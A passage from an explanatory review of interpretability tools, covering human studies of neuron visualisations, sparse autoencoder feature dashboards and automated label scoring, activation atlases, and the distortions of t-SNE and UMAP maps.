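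The score matched the 2023 human data closely. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. The human scores for each unit are noisy because only about 30 people judged it, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82.

They then made predictions before collecting any new answers. In GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The average score was 0.99 in both networks for the units predicted to be easy, and 0.63 and 0.59 for those predicted to be hard. When 236 people did the task, their accuracy was close to these figures, and the correlation for individual units was 0.85. This is better evidence than the match with old data because the researchers made their predictions first.

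The program uses the network under study only to sort photographs by activation. It then compares how the photographs look, which is enough to predict how well people do on the original task. People may well do the task the same way, by matching appearances. A high score would then mean that a unit's most activating photographs resemble one another and differ from its least activating ones. The unit that responds to birds against the sky would score well whether it detects the bird or the sky.

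Because they didn't have to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Most networks scored in a middle range, with larger differences among the best and the worst. Networks that classify images more accurately tended to have lower scores, and the same pattern appeared while individual networks were training. The 2023 study had found no clear trend with photographs, but it covered only nine networks and a small sample of units from each. It was designed to detect differences of 10 points or more, so it could easily have missed a weaker trend.

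The trend may depend on the measure. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses other automatic measures of how clear and how similar a component's example images are, and its researchers also compared these measures with human judgements. It also finds that vision transformers are usually harder to interpret. Among convolutional networks, however, smaller and less accurate ones are usually less interpretable, the opposite of what the 2024 trend would suggest. Neither study supports the idea that greater accuracy generally makes units easier to interpret.

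Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that researchers will use the score to train more interpretable networks. Researchers who do this will need to check the results with a different test, because training could raise the score by making each unit's top photographs look more alike without making the network's computation easier to follow.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Units may be the wrong thing to test. If a network spreads its features across many units, people might predict features from a sparse autoencoder better than they predict units. There is little evidence from human studies on this for image networks. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study that started with 21 people and covered two features from an autoencoder trained on bird photographs, one that responded to branches and one that responded to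 water.

Participants saw five photographs that strongly activated a feature. A four-by-four grid divided each photograph into patches, each scored 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high activation. Participants wrote down what they thought the feature detected, then predicted the score of every patch in ten new photographs, five with high activations and five chosen at random. This task is more demanding than the two-photograph task because participants have to predict where in the photograph the feature responds and how strongly.

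The researchers dropped five people whose descriptions of both features were missing or too vague. Most of the remaining 16 correctly named branches and water, but found the predictions harder. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and varied widely between people. People could therefore name a feature correctly and still be far from knowing how it behaves across a picture. Including the five dropped people would probably have made the results worse.

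The study's main purpose was to check an automatic score. A language model read captions of the patches, described the feature and predicted the activations from its own description. It did better than people, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 test images, its success correlated with theirs at 0.62, but the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Both features were easy to name, so the study cannot show whether the score would separate a clear feature from a confusing one. It also had no group without a display and no comparison with ordinary units, so it cannot show whether autoencoder features are easier for people to predict.

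The automatic measures conflict on that last point. For bird photographs and the final layer of one network, the language model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 for autoencoder features and 0.28 for the network's own units. The units scored slightly better on a second measure, which is based on how alike a component's activating images are. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset.

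*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers many more features but uses an easier task. Four people and two AI models looked at synthetic images for 100 randomly chosen autoencoder features, without knowing which method had produced the images. They described what the images had in common and rated their clarity from 1 to 4. Images from a new method, EnergyDPS, received higher ratings than those from MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image. None of the raters had to predict an activation, so clear images of the wrong concept could have scored just as well.

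### Single units and the work of researchers

A researcher who uses these images could accept all of these results and still object that the experiments test the wrong skill. Researchers usually look through many units, notice that some seem related, such as an ear detector and a fur detector that both feed a dog detector, and then check the idea by other means. They seldom look at one unit for a few seconds and guess its response to a photograph. An image could be useful even if only one in ten of the ideas it suggests is good, provided the ideas are quick and easy to check. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their task is only one way to measure how informative a display is, and they list combinations of units as a topic for later work.

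Zimmermann and colleagues argued in 2023 that the task closely mirrors how researchers use these images. That seems too strong, because although researchers also interpret units from their most extreme images, they have more time, more kinds of evidence and a chance to change their minds. In the same paper, Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge assuming that individual units stand for features. They argue that this assumption can't be entirely wrong because people do better than chance, though that result doesn't rule out other ways of storing features.

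The objection supports looking at images in general more than it supports using synthetic ones. Researchers can also get ideas from photographs, which are easier to find and worked about as well or better in every comparison here. Synthetic images might still suggest ideas that photographs do not, as with the diagonal composition that Szokalski and Modrzejewski found in Stable Diffusion. But that is one example, and none of these experiments measured how many ideas people had or how many proved correct.

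Studying groups of units instead of single units also does not remove the problem with moderate activations. On an ordinary photograph, most units in a group are far below their maximum, and people's predictions were already much worse at the 99th percentile. Mistakes could also add up. If a researcher interprets each unit correctly four times in five, and the mistakes are independent, they will get every unit in a group of five right only about a third of the time. But the mistakes may not be independent, because knowing that a unit takes its input from an ear detector and a fur detector could correct a bad first guess about it.

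An experiment could test which effect is larger. People would predict how switching off one of several connected units affects another. One group would see synthetic images for the units, a second would see photographs, and a third would see only the connections.

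## Example lists and feature dashboards for language models

For image networks, photographs helped people predict a unit's responses about as well as synthesised images did, or better. Researchers who study language models mostly skip synthesis. They search a large collection of text for the passages that most strongly activate a unit or feature, and read them. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, describe the usual routine as inspecting these examples, browsing features one at a time and searching for a concept by meaning.

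### Why researchers search text instead of synthesising it

A program can adjust an image in small steps, and every step leaves a valid image. It can also adjust the vector that represents a token this way, but the resulting vector usually matches no token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, point out that replacing this vector with the nearest real token can leave very little activation.

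Newer methods therefore swap whole tokens. They use the gradient to shortlist replacements, run the model on each candidate and keep the best. Maximising activation alone produces gibberish, just as it produces noise in images, so Thompson and colleagues subtract a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability. A heavier penalty makes the text more readable but usually weakens the activation.

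They tried this on a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example". The program found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, and that stacked phrases such as "i.e. for example" activate it even more strongly. A search of ordinary text would be unlikely to find these. But across 60 runs from different random starting prompts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can miss the text that activates the neuron most.

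In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) reduce this problem by running several searches in parallel and keeping them separate, so that they don't all settle on the same poor answer. Their method beat three earlier ones on sparse autoencoder features from the model Gemma 2 2B, and they conclude that synthesis is now workable for language models.

Searching still takes less computing time when there are many features. One synthesis run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so one run for each of 16,384 features would take about 15 days. A search runs the model over the text only once, because the same pass can record examples for every feature. Synthesis makes more sense for studying a handful of features.

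### The parts of a dashboard

A feature dashboard gathers the evidence about one feature on a single page. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a feature from layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B with the automated label "references to plants and plant-related topics".

The largest part of most dashboards is a list of top-activating texts, with darker shading or a coloured underline on tokens where the activation is higher. A reader can infer from this list what activates the feature most and on which word. The text that causes the activation may come before the marked token, because the activation at one token also depends on the tokens before it. Dashboards often show only a short snippet, which may leave out this earlier text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that many features no longer activated on their own examples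 once these were cut to ten tokens on either side.

Better dashboards also show examples from lower activation ranges, so a reader can check whether the concept still holds when the feature is only moderately active. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a feature whose top examples all concern nuclear weapons. The examples that activate it less strongly mention troops, threats and military operations, so "international conflict" would describe it better. The top examples for another feature concern the Space Shuttle, but one of the weaker ones is about a person being "shuttled" from place to place.

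A histogram shows how many texts or tokens fall into each range of activation. Many dashboards also give the share of all text on which the feature is active. Readers can use both to judge how typical the top examples are. Suppose a feature activates on 10,000 tokens but exceeds half its maximum activation on only 50 of them. A list of all 50 would cover only 0.5% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

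Another panel lists the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The program computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

s = Ud

Here d is the feature's direction in the residual stream, and U is the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to convert the residual stream into token scores. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and d were (2, 1). If the row of U for "garden" were (1, 1), its score would be 3, and if the row for "engine" were (−1, 0), its score would be −2. The feature would push the model towards "garden" and away from "engine". This calculation ignores every layer between the feature and the output. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the list for a feature in layer 4 is a weaker guide to what the model will write than the list for a feature near the end.

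The automated label is a short description that a language model writes after reading some of the examples. It lets people search thousands of features by meaning, but it adds no evidence about the feature. One text that strongly activated the plant feature used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature responds partly to the word itself, which a reader would not guess from the label. Li and colleagues' tool, ConceptViz, helps users find such cases by ranking sample texts both by activation and by similarity to the label. It plots one ranking against the other, so users can look for mismatches by reading the texts far from the diagonal.

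Some dashboards also let the reader experiment. One option is to type in new text and see where the feature activates. Another is steering, in which the program adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

a ← a + αd

Steering the plant feature with a positive α made a story about a garden focus more on plants, while a negative α shifted it toward surroundings and emotions. Steering is the only part of the page that tests whether changing the feature changes the output, though a large α may push the activations far outside their normal range.

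### The main public browser

Most people who read such dashboards can find them on Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. In November 2026, its home page offered search over more than 50 million features and other directions, and more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data. The site also announced that month that it had 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. It covers models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and university groups have all released features there.

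Users can search for features by the meaning of their labels, or enter text to find the features that respond to it most. Each dashboard has the feature's top activations, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, its activation density and a box for testing new text. Users can also steer models, share lists of features, embed a dashboard in another web page or fetch the data with their own programs. A separate view shows attribution graphs.

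A dashboard on the site can show only examples found in the text used to build it. Li and colleagues report that the examples for the Gemma 2 features used in ConceptViz come from 36,864 segments of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. A trigger that occurs once in 100 million tokens will almost certainly be missing from the list.

### Scoring a machine-written label

People can't check millions of labels by hand, so researchers have automated the checking too. According to Tian and colleagues, Bills and colleagues first proposed the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). One language model is given examples of a neuron's activations and writes a label. A second model, the simulator, is given only the label and some new text, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token. It is in effect the participant in a forward simulation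 test. The closer its estimates are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

Correlation is a simple way to compare the two lists of numbers. In this invented example, the text is "Our dog chased another puppy":

| | Our | dog | chased | another | puppy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| Simulated from "dogs of any age" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.92 |
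| Simulated from "the word 'dog'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

The simulator doesn't need to get the scale right, because doubling all of its estimates would leave the correlation unchanged. The second label scores 0.79 even though it misses one of the two words that activate the neuron, so a fairly high score doesn't rule out a large gap in a label.

Later scores replace numerical estimates with simpler questions. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three from Paulo and colleagues. For the detection score, a language model reads the label and decides which of several texts activate the feature. For the fuzz score, it sees texts that activate the feature, with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the right tokens or on random ones. For the embedding score, a program replaces the language model as judge. It turns the label and the texts into vectors, and the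 score is the probability that a text that activates the feature is closer to the label than one that doesn't. Guessing gives about 0.5 on all three.

These scores can help identify what is wrong with a label. A label that scores well on detection and badly on fuzz probably captures the topic of the texts but misses which words matter. However, all of these tests use language models or other programs to check labels that a language model wrote, on text the researchers chose.

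### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The choice of text can change what a unit appears to mean. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these lists would probably have named the neuron with confidence, and someone who saw another would have chosen a different name.

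To find out how common this was, two annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list held top-activating or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists for neurons, 27 of 33 lists for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. There was no reason to think the random directions were meaningful. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

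Part of the explanation is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of its activation space. The sentences furthest along any given direction are often neighbours, so they resemble one another. In another dataset, the sentences furthest along the same direction lie in a different region and share something else. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a unit or direction to represent the concept the examples share.

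The study looked mainly at the last layer of one small model and predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, so its figures may not carry over to today's dashboards. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that drawing examples from a mixed collection of text may avoid the illusion. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text, because the top examples would then all come from that kind. Showing the top examples from each source separately would make this easier to notice.

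### Features that miss their own concept

A list of texts that activate a feature doesn't show the texts that should have activated it but didn't. The detection score mostly misses these too, because its negative cases are randomly chosen texts. If a label is "watermelons", few of those texts will mention watermelons, so the test seldom checks whether the feature fails to activate on some texts that do.

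Tian and colleagues designed a test for this gap. They gave a language model 15 examples that activate a feature and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They left the feature's label out of the instructions because labels are often too broad, and a text written to fit a broad label could fail to activate even a sensitive feature.

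They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features from Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Eight did not activate on any, although three of these may have failed to activate because their new texts began with the words meant to trigger them.

The 82 features are only about 6% of the well-labelled ones, but the sample was favourable. The researchers started with 10,000 features and dropped almost four fifths of them for being too rare or for not activating reliably on shortened examples. The remaining features were probably simpler than average.

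The texts seem to have been fair tests. Human annotators who did not know each text's source rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from that feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples. They rated texts only for features with high label scores, where a failure is most surprising.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training can reduce the number of active features by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. The dashboard for the mathematics feature still looks fine because its top examples are all about mathematics. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 from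 the same layer. Low sensitivity matters most to someone who uses a feature to flag something, such as harmful requests, because they can't assume a request is harmless when the feature is inactive.

### Searching a collection for failed labels

A reader who opens one dashboard at a time cannot tell which of 16,384 feature labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help interpretability researchers find the wrong labels. Three language models each label every feature, and each label gets detection, fuzz and embedding scores. Since nobody knows the correct label, the tool uses agreement among the three models as a substitute.

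The user begins with pairs of features with similar directions and looks for concepts that the dictionary has split arbitrarily. One expert found a feature that activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that activated only on "state". The fault was visible only when the two were side by side. The user then reads examples of single features, five from each quarter of the activation range, and decides whether the labels fit. If they don't, the user decides whether the labels missed a pattern in the wording, the labels missed the context, or the examples had no coherent pattern. A classifier learns from these decisions and extends them to the rest of the collection.

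Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on features from Gemma-2-9b and made between 138 and 168 judgements. A classifier then extended these judgements, and 45% to 51% of the features counted as well explained. Most of the others had no coherent pattern, which would mean better labels can't fix them.

Those proportions depend heavily on the classifier, which was not very accurate. One of DECODE's developers, with help from a language model, prepared reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Agreement with these answers was measured by macro-F1, which gives each of the five possible verdicts equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the verdicts the classifier extrapolated from them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Overall, each session scored 0.37 to 0.41, hardly better than the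 0.36 from fixed cut-offs on the automatic scores.

Pooling the three experts' judgements raised the result to 0.62. But in the pooled version, each of the 233 features has a human judgement, so the figure doesn't measure how well the tool handles the other 16,000 or so. The tool may do better on those than its low scores suggest, since DECODE is designed to send difficult cases to the experts.

The best argument for human checking is that experts caught far more of the features without a coherent pattern. The automatic cut-offs caught only 10% of these features and accepted 58% as well explained, while the experts caught 67% to 87% in their sessions. The reference answers reflect one developer's judgement, but the gap is large.

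The order in which people read the evidence may also matter. One expert read the machine-written labels before the examples and later reversed three decisions. The two who read the examples first did not reverse any. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three people, but it is a reason to put the label at the bottom of a dashboard, which is easy to do.

### Ranking features by a classifier's mistakes

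Practitioners usually want to know why a model makes mistakes, and most features are unrelated to those mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer for models that sort texts into categories. Their main example uses 6,144 features from a sparse autoencoder to study a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology.

For each feature, SAEfarer counts how many of the articles that activate it fall into each combination of true and predicted category. If a feature activates on 200 articles, and the model has mistaken 30 technology articles among them for business, the feature's score for that mistake is 15%. When the user chooses a kind of mistake, the tool lists the features with the highest scores first. Each feature's dashboard also charts how the predicted probabilities change with the feature's activation.

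The ranking treats weak and strong activations alike, although weak ones tend to be less consistent. It also shows only that a feature and a mistake occur together, not that the feature contributes to the mistake.

Five doctoral students who knew about sparse autoencoders tried SAEfarer, each in a two-hour session with 30 minutes of free exploration. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave it an average score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". They found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles, since a snippet often wasn't enough to tell whether the model or the article's official category was wrong. They also wanted to study several features together, and some doubted the quality of the features. The study did not measure whether anyone correctly explained a mistake, and none of the students took part as a working practitioner.

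Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students, three of whom had worked on explaining AI systems. The students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and another 20 exploring a subject of their choice. Their average rating for each question was between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5, and all of them said they would use the tool again. However, no group did the same tasks with another tool, and the published results don't include how many students found a suitable feature.

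None of these three studies asked people to predict a feature's activation on new text, so there is still no result for language-model dashboards comparable to those from the experiments with photographs. Some users wanted to run such checks themselves. One DECODE expert asked for a box where they could type new text and see whether the feature activated. SAEfarer has one, but its users found features whose behaviour they could not reproduce there. A snippet copied from the examples may produce a different activation because the rest of the article is missing.

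## Activation atlases and other maps of activation space

A feature dashboard shows one feature at a time, so a reader would have to open many of them to see how a whole layer is organised. For an overview, researchers draw maps that place similar items close together. The items may be activation vectors recorded from many inputs, or feature directions from a dictionary. The best-known map of an image network is the activation atlas, introduced for GoogLeNet in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019).

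### Building an atlas

The program runs the network on one million images chosen at random from ImageNet's training set. From each image, it keeps one layer's activation vector at a single random position away from the edges. This gives a million vectors of up to several hundred numbers each, though Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

A projection algorithm, usually UMAP, then places each vector on a plane so that similar vectors tend to be near one another. The program lays a grid over the plane and averages the original vectors in each cell.

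Next, it synthesises an image for each average v, using the optimisation methods of feature visualization. The simplest objective would be the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the synthetic image produces. The atlas uses

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This score is the dot product of h and v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them, so it puts more weight on direction than the dot product alone. Suppose v has length 1. One image produces a vector of length 10 at 60 degrees to v, and another produces a vector of length 4 in the same direction as v. The dot products are 5 and 4, so the first image scores higher. With n = 1, the scores become 2.5 and 4, and the second image scores higher because it matches the pattern of activations in v.

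Cells that contain more activations can be drawn larger. Each cell is also labeled with the output class it supports most. To choose the label, the program uses the attribution formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* to estimate how much each activation contributes to every class score, then averages the estimates within the cell. In early layers these labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its surroundings is weak evidence of the class.

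In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill the top left. Fur and backs appear below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which turns into beaches and water. Fruit is elsewhere, sorted mostly by colour. Sand and water are in separate cells in this layer, and both support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, a single cell shows sand and water together.

### Checking an idea from the atlas

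Carter and colleagues also drew smaller atlases that compare two classes. They kept the activations that contributed strongly to the classes and arranged them from left to right by how much more they supported one class than the other. They placed similar activations at similar heights.

"Activation Atlas" compared "grey whale" with "great white shark" and found that one of the images favouring the shark looked like a baseball. The paper suggested that the network might be using the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to an image should make the network more likely to classify the image as a shark. Pasting a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark". Enlarging the baseball changed the answer to "baseball".

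The result from one photograph could be due to chance, so the researchers ran a larger test that also covered other pairs of classes, such as "snorkel" and "scuba diver". For each pair, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 40% of images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise for comparison, because any patch might change the answer by covering part of the original object.

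Because Carter and colleagues predicted the effect before testing it, the result is good evidence that baseballs push the network towards "shark". It doesn't show that the stitching is responsible, which would require also testing a baseball without stitching. They add that many comparisons reveal no such patch, that some images suggest patches that don't work, and that they tried only one network. They report no study of whether other people could make similar discoveries with an atlas.

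### What averaging hides

A cell's image shows the average of the activations in the cell, which may not resemble any of them. If half of the vectors in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), so the synthesised image combines two patterns that never occurred together. Rare patterns can also disappear. If 98 vectors in a cell come from dog fur and two come from carpets, the average will be almost the same as for dog fur alone.

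A finer grid reduces both problems but produces more images to look through. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the grid size to choosing the bar width in a histogram, and some of their atlases use a finer grid as the reader zooms in. They also tried grouping the vectors with clustering algorithms, which would guarantee that each average lies near activations the network produces. They preferred the atlas because they found the clustered images worse-looking and harder to interpret, but the clustered version could still be more faithful to the network.

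An atlas shows only what appears in the sampled images, and it can't show which channels combine to form a pattern. Similar patterns appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers. For the same reason, researchers learn little from comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

Everything so far depends on the projection, because it decides which activations share a cell. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced one of the two common methods. It starts by converting the distance dᵢⱼ between two points in the original space into a probability that point i would pick point j as its neighbour:

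p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The algorithm chooses a separate width σᵢ for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, called the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50. The two directions are then combined into one value for each pair among the n points:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j | i) + p(i | j)] / 2n

On the map, where the distance between the points is Dᵢⱼ, their similarity qᵢⱼ is proportional to

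1 / (1 + Dᵢⱼ²)

The algorithm moves the points around to minimise

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair of close neighbours has a large p, so placing them far apart on the map adds a lot to the sum that the algorithm minimises. A distant pair has a p close to zero and adds almost nothing, whether the points were 50 or 500 units apart in the original space. The q values must add up to 1, so the algorithm pushes distant pairs apart to leave more of that total for the neighbours, but it does little to preserve their original distances.

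UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018), works in a similar way but begins by finding the k nearest neighbours of each point. The link from point i to a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

w = exp(−max(0, d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the strongest link always has a weight of 1. The algorithm sets σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Every pair without a link has a weight of 0. After merging the weights from the two ends of each link, UMAP arranges the points to minimise

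−Σ [w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s)]

where s is the similarity of two points on the map, which falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart.

### Why sizes and gaps can mean nothing

A small example shows how much information the weights leave out. Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 7, form one cluster. Four more, at 1,000, 1,010, 1,030 and 1,070, form a second cluster that is ten times as wide. With k = 3, each point's neighbours are the other three points in its cluster.

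The point at 0 has neighbours at distances of 1, 3 and 7, which receive weights of 1, 0.48 and 0.11. The point at 1,000 has neighbours at distances of 10, 30 and 70, but its ρ and σ are also ten times as large, so the weights are the same. This holds for the other points too, so the layout step has no information about the clusters' relative widths or the gap between them. If the second cluster started at 1,000,000, the weights would be identical.

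Real clusters usually have some links between them, and a larger k adds more, so a map can preserve some of the overall arrangement. But the reader can't tell from the picture how much of that arrangement is preserved.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) show similar effects with t-SNE in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. They made two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, but they appeared about the same size in the maps. They also made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 reproduced this arrangement well, but lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. When each cluster had 200 points, none of the perplexity values they tried reproduced the arrangement well.

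Apparent clusters can be false as well. A t-SNE map of 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions showed distinct clumps when its perplexity was set to 2. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP can also turn noise into apparent structure, especially in small samples. An atlas built from a million activations is less prone to this problem than a map of a few hundred features.

### Measured distortion and the dispute about it

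The most detailed measurements come from biology, where researchers use these maps to display the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. It measured the mismatch by Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7; at 0.7, only about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. The mismatch generally grew with the size of the dataset.

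The maps also distorted the larger-scale relationships between cell types. For each type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance. The rankings from the maps had correlations of 0.4 or less with those from the original data, and some were reversed. The two researchers argue that distortion on this scale is unavoidable. By their calculation, keeping every distance among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

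To show how arbitrary the shapes are, they trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. The elephant map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such maps do more harm than good in exploratory analysis.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They instead measured how many of each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were of the same type as the cell. The share was more than 90% with t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% for the elephant. The types had come from a clustering algorithm, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so they repeated the test on simulated data with known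 types and reached the same conclusion.

Lause and colleagues' results also confirm part of the criticism. t-SNE and UMAP preserved more than 15% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data, and the elephant-shaped map less than 5%, but no method reached 40%. A cell's neighbours on the map are usually of the right type, but most are not the cells closest to it in the original data. Lause and colleagues agree that people should not take measurements from these maps and should check any idea against the original data, but they still recommend the maps for finding ideas.

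They are more convincing about the elephant, since a map that mixes up cell types is clearly worse for most purposes. Neither paper measured maps of neural networks, so the exact figures may not apply to them, but the difference between the right type and the right neighbour still matters. An atlas averages many activations in each grid cell, so some wrong neighbours do little harm if most of them are of the same general kind. A reader who clicks on a feature to find the most similar ones needs the exact neighbours, and a list computed in the original space is safer than the map.

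### What people use the maps for

According to *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by Xia and colleagues found that people identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP. They compared distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which it varies most. However, clusters that are separate in the original space often overlap in PCA maps.

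Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis systems. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but they often also used t-SNE and UMAP to compare distances or densities. This use continued in papers published after well-known guides had warned against it, so the warnings seem to have had little effect.

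Interviews with 12 people who use such maps in their research suggest why. Five had trouble choosing a final map because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of these five did not know how to choose the settings properly. Three of the 12 said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might object to a less familiar method.

Experience also affects what people get from a map. *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies* describes sessions in which people compared maps of different datasets. Those who worked with single-cell data immediately looked for groups that were larger in one dataset than in the other, and welcomed a view that highlighted them. Several machine learning researchers could see the highlighted groups but were unsure what to conclude from them. These are comments from a few people, not measurements of how well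 they understood the data.

### Maps of language-model features

For language models, researchers often map the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of individual activations. Each point represents one feature, and its position depends on the direction the decoder has learned for it. Features with similar directions appear close together, even if they are rarely active on the same text.

The AI company Anthropic published influential maps of this kind. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to place features from dictionaries of different sizes on the same map. It showed where one feature in a small dictionary corresponded to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues let readers explore the surroundings of selected features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Features for other places in San Francisco,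 such as Alcatraz, appeared near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance.

A map of every feature soon becomes too crowded to read, and many of its points stand for features with no clear meaning. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a list of concepts. One of its lists has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. The paper's tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, searches about 65,000 features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B. It converts the concepts and the features' automated labels into vectors and keeps the features whose labels are similar enough to a concept.

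The tool shows the selected features as an ordinary UMAP map and as a graph made by an algorithm called Ball Mapper. Ball Mapper picks some of the features as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each, until the balls cover every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. For example, if four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 5 and the radius is 1, balls centred on 0, 2 and 5 cover them all. The balls centred on 0 and 2 both contain the point at 1, so their nodes are linked, while the node for the ball centred on 5 has no links.

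The algorithm computes these links in the original space, so the projection doesn't distort them. Distances between nodes on the screen still have no exact meaning, and the links depend on the radius of the balls. By default, the tool shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features.

In one example, a node contained three features related to music albums. Two of them were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the UMAP map. Another node, on the boundary between food and animals, contained sugar, honey and bee. A search for "fox" mainly found features about Fox News, although the nearest neighbour was "wolf".

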